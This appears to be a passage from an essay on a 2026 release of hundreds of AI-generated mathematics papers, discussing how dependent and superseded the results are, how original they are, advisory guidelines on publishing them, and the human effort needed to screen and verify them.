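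Other results depend on each other. One 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The proof relies on two other new results in the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of the three arguments had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, there would be a 73 percent chance that the theorem was proved. The zeta function result, which four other papers in the release cite, is more secure because it has a Lean proof that an outsider has replicated.

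None of this gives an effective number for the release. The formulas from the discussion of repetition require a measure of how similar the proofs are, or how often they share an error, and nobody seems to have measured either.

### Results overtaken within weeks

Later theorems have superseded at least three of the October results. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture is that a set containing a line segment in every direction must have full dimension, however thin it is. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof for all dimensions on 26 October, less than three weeks later.

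The zeros that the Riemann hypothesis places on a single line all lie in a vertical strip around it, with real parts between 0 and 1. The October paper on the zeta function proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result excluded a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a sliver that narrows with height. The result was superseded about six weeks later, when the Riemann proof of 20 November excluded everything except the centre line.

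The third result was about the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries like the determinant, but with only plus signs. The October release contained a cubic lower bound on the size of the determinant needed to express a permanent. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, with Lean verification, that no method can compute the permanent in polynomial time, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Determinants can be computed in polynomial time, so no determinant of polynomial size, cubic or larger, can express every permanent.

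These three results remain true, but someone who wants only the strongest known theorem no longer needs them. If we counted only results that no later theorem implies, the count would have dropped by at least three in two months. The methods may still be useful, especially if an earlier proof is easier to follow than the proof of the stronger theorem.

A result can also be useful before it is overtaken. At a dinner on 19 November, the evening before news came of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone asked Scott Aaronson whether AI would need several more years to prove it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls warning against such confidence and citing the October result.

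The two proofs about the permanent also show how systems from different companies overlap. Anthropic released its proof a few hours before OpenAI did. Counted separately, each company has a major theorem, but it is the same theorem, so together they have only one.

### How original the results are

Calegari called the zeta function result "a very strong intermediate result" and said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote both him and a comment on X that there was "nothing much" original in the result. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers survive a series of exclusions, but describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

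The two comments may both be right, because a theorem can be surprising even if its proof mostly combines known tools. An analyst who counts new statements would include this result, while one who counts new methods might count only the sieve, or nothing.

Nobody has sorted the whole release into papers that contain important new ideas and papers that mostly mix existing techniques. Scientific American expected that mathematicians would need months to understand the papers and tell which are which. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results (21 percent), but the type of result is little help in sorting them, because a counterexample can require a new construction and a general proof can reuse an old argument.

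In August, a reader mentioned rumours of many unreleased results. Calegari replied that one could surely generate a huge number of results that would be publishable in a reasonable journal if people had written them, though not necessarily in a good or great one. That fairly described most of what AI had produced until then, but at least three of the October results are far above that level.

### What people had done by December

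People sorted the release much faster than they could study it. Fortnow's catalogue describes the repository as of 7 October, the day after the release. It gives the titles and abstracts of 188 papers in 103 families, mostly on computing and combinatorics. On 8 October, Calegari published a digest of some of the results. Leech and colleagues published notes on 10 October about the significance and originality of individual results, and whether anyone could build on them.

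For the zeta function result, they link to a follow-up paper from October. This is weak evidence of understanding, since the paper may use only the theorem, as Neroli's does. The four papers in the release that cite it may also use only the theorem, and a machine wrote them.

Teaching takes longer to organise, and OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI. It also promised to improve the exposition and citations in future releases. Pearl reports that on 26 October the company announced three more results under a new publishing plan and had already given them to expert "shepherds" to complete. They included the Kakeya proof and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

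The shepherds make the human side easier to count. If an expert comes to understand each of the three results, the gap ratio for that batch will be 1. So far, the ratio only compares results with assignments.

Calculating a gap ratio for the 372 earlier results requires knowing how many of them people have understood, and nobody seems to have collected that number. An invented figure shows how much the ratio would depend on the unit. Suppose people come to understand 20 of the results within a year, all of them complete solutions to problems on the list of 500, including the three most important. The gap ratio would then be about 19 for all problems with a result, 12 for complete solutions, 4.5 for problems on the list and 1 for the most important results. Counted in papers, it would also be about 19 if understanding a result meant reading its whole family and these 20 families were of average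 size.

Oral defences of a random sample of the results could replace the invented 20 with an estimate.

### The advisory group's recommendations

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published guidelines for AI companies on 29 September, a week before the release. Constantin reports that the group asked companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models, and to disclose the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. It warned that research with such models could create a "two-tier system" in which companies advance faster than mathematicians elsewhere.

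The group also advised companies to publish results without waiting for people to check or even fully understand them, according to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on Nature. OpenAI did so. It also published estimates of its computing and the number of problems it had attempted, but released the prompts for only ten results. The results came from a private model. Some of the manuscripts are dated 23 September, before the guidelines appeared. The group left it to mathematicians to judge how well OpenAI had complied.

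The advice on early publication conflicts with Tao's rule that authors should wait until they can give an expert talk on a result. Kevin Buzzard defended early publication, arguing that people waste resources by working on a theorem that somebody has already proved. Some mathematicians complained that the release had beaten them to results they were working on. Alvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut asked why OpenAI had published hundreds of solutions at once. Levent Alpöge expected some people to end projects early.

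A solution can therefore affect a mathematician's decisions on the day it appears, even if nobody understands the proof. A student who has spent two years on a problem needs to know that it has been solved, and usually benefits from finding out sooner. Effects outside mathematics are harder to find. For example, Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the zeta function result. It removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast.

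Tao's rule would reduce the number of unexplained results in circulation only by keeping them inside the company. The number of proofs that nobody understands would stay the same, and people outside would waste time on solved problems. Early publication therefore seems better, provided that authors label what nobody has checked, although readers would have to do more of the sorting.

### A smaller gap but more to sift

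According to the table, a reader interested only in the most important results has about three to learn, but somebody first had to find those three among 372. The time this takes is the screening burden, and it depends on everything machines issue, however little of it matters.

The work of sifting results can therefore grow while the gap in important results shrinks. Suppose a specialist needs half an hour to decide whether a result deserves closer study. Sifting 372 results takes 186 hours, or nearly five working weeks. If three are important and people understand one of them, the gap ratio in important results is 3. Suppose machines produce ten times as many results the following year, and six are important, of which people understand four. The ratio falls to 1.5, but sifting takes 1,860 hours, about a full working year.

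Checking correctness takes longer than this first look. First Proof needed roughly 100 referee reports for 39 solutions. At that rate, the 216 results without complete Lean proofs would need about 550 reports.

If 100 mathematicians each sifted the 372 results on their own, they would spend 18,600 hours in total. One group could save the others nearly all that time by sifting the results and publishing its judgements. Fortnow's catalogue already reduces a computer scientist's search from 722 papers to at most 188. But a shared list is less useful to people with unusual interests, since a result that is minor to most mathematicians may be what one of them needs.

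### Whether machines can do the sifting

Machines can take over much of the checking for correctness. But Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so an expert can check it quickly even though the paper has 199 pages. A statement that relies on many new definitions takes longer.

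Agents that look for errors in ordinary proofs can also help, but their reports are additional output, and somebody has to decide whether a reported mistake is real and whether it invalidates the proof.

Judging importance is harder to automate. The list of 500 leading problems is already a form of machine screening, since AI systems compiled it. A mathematician who looked only at the 90 results on the list would need 45 hours instead of 186, but might miss something just as important among the other 282.

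Checking a random sample of those 282 would reveal common mistakes but could easily miss a rare one. If the list left out only one result of the highest importance, a sample of 50 would have an 18 percent chance of including it. A 90 percent chance would require checking 254 results, which is almost as much work as checking them all.
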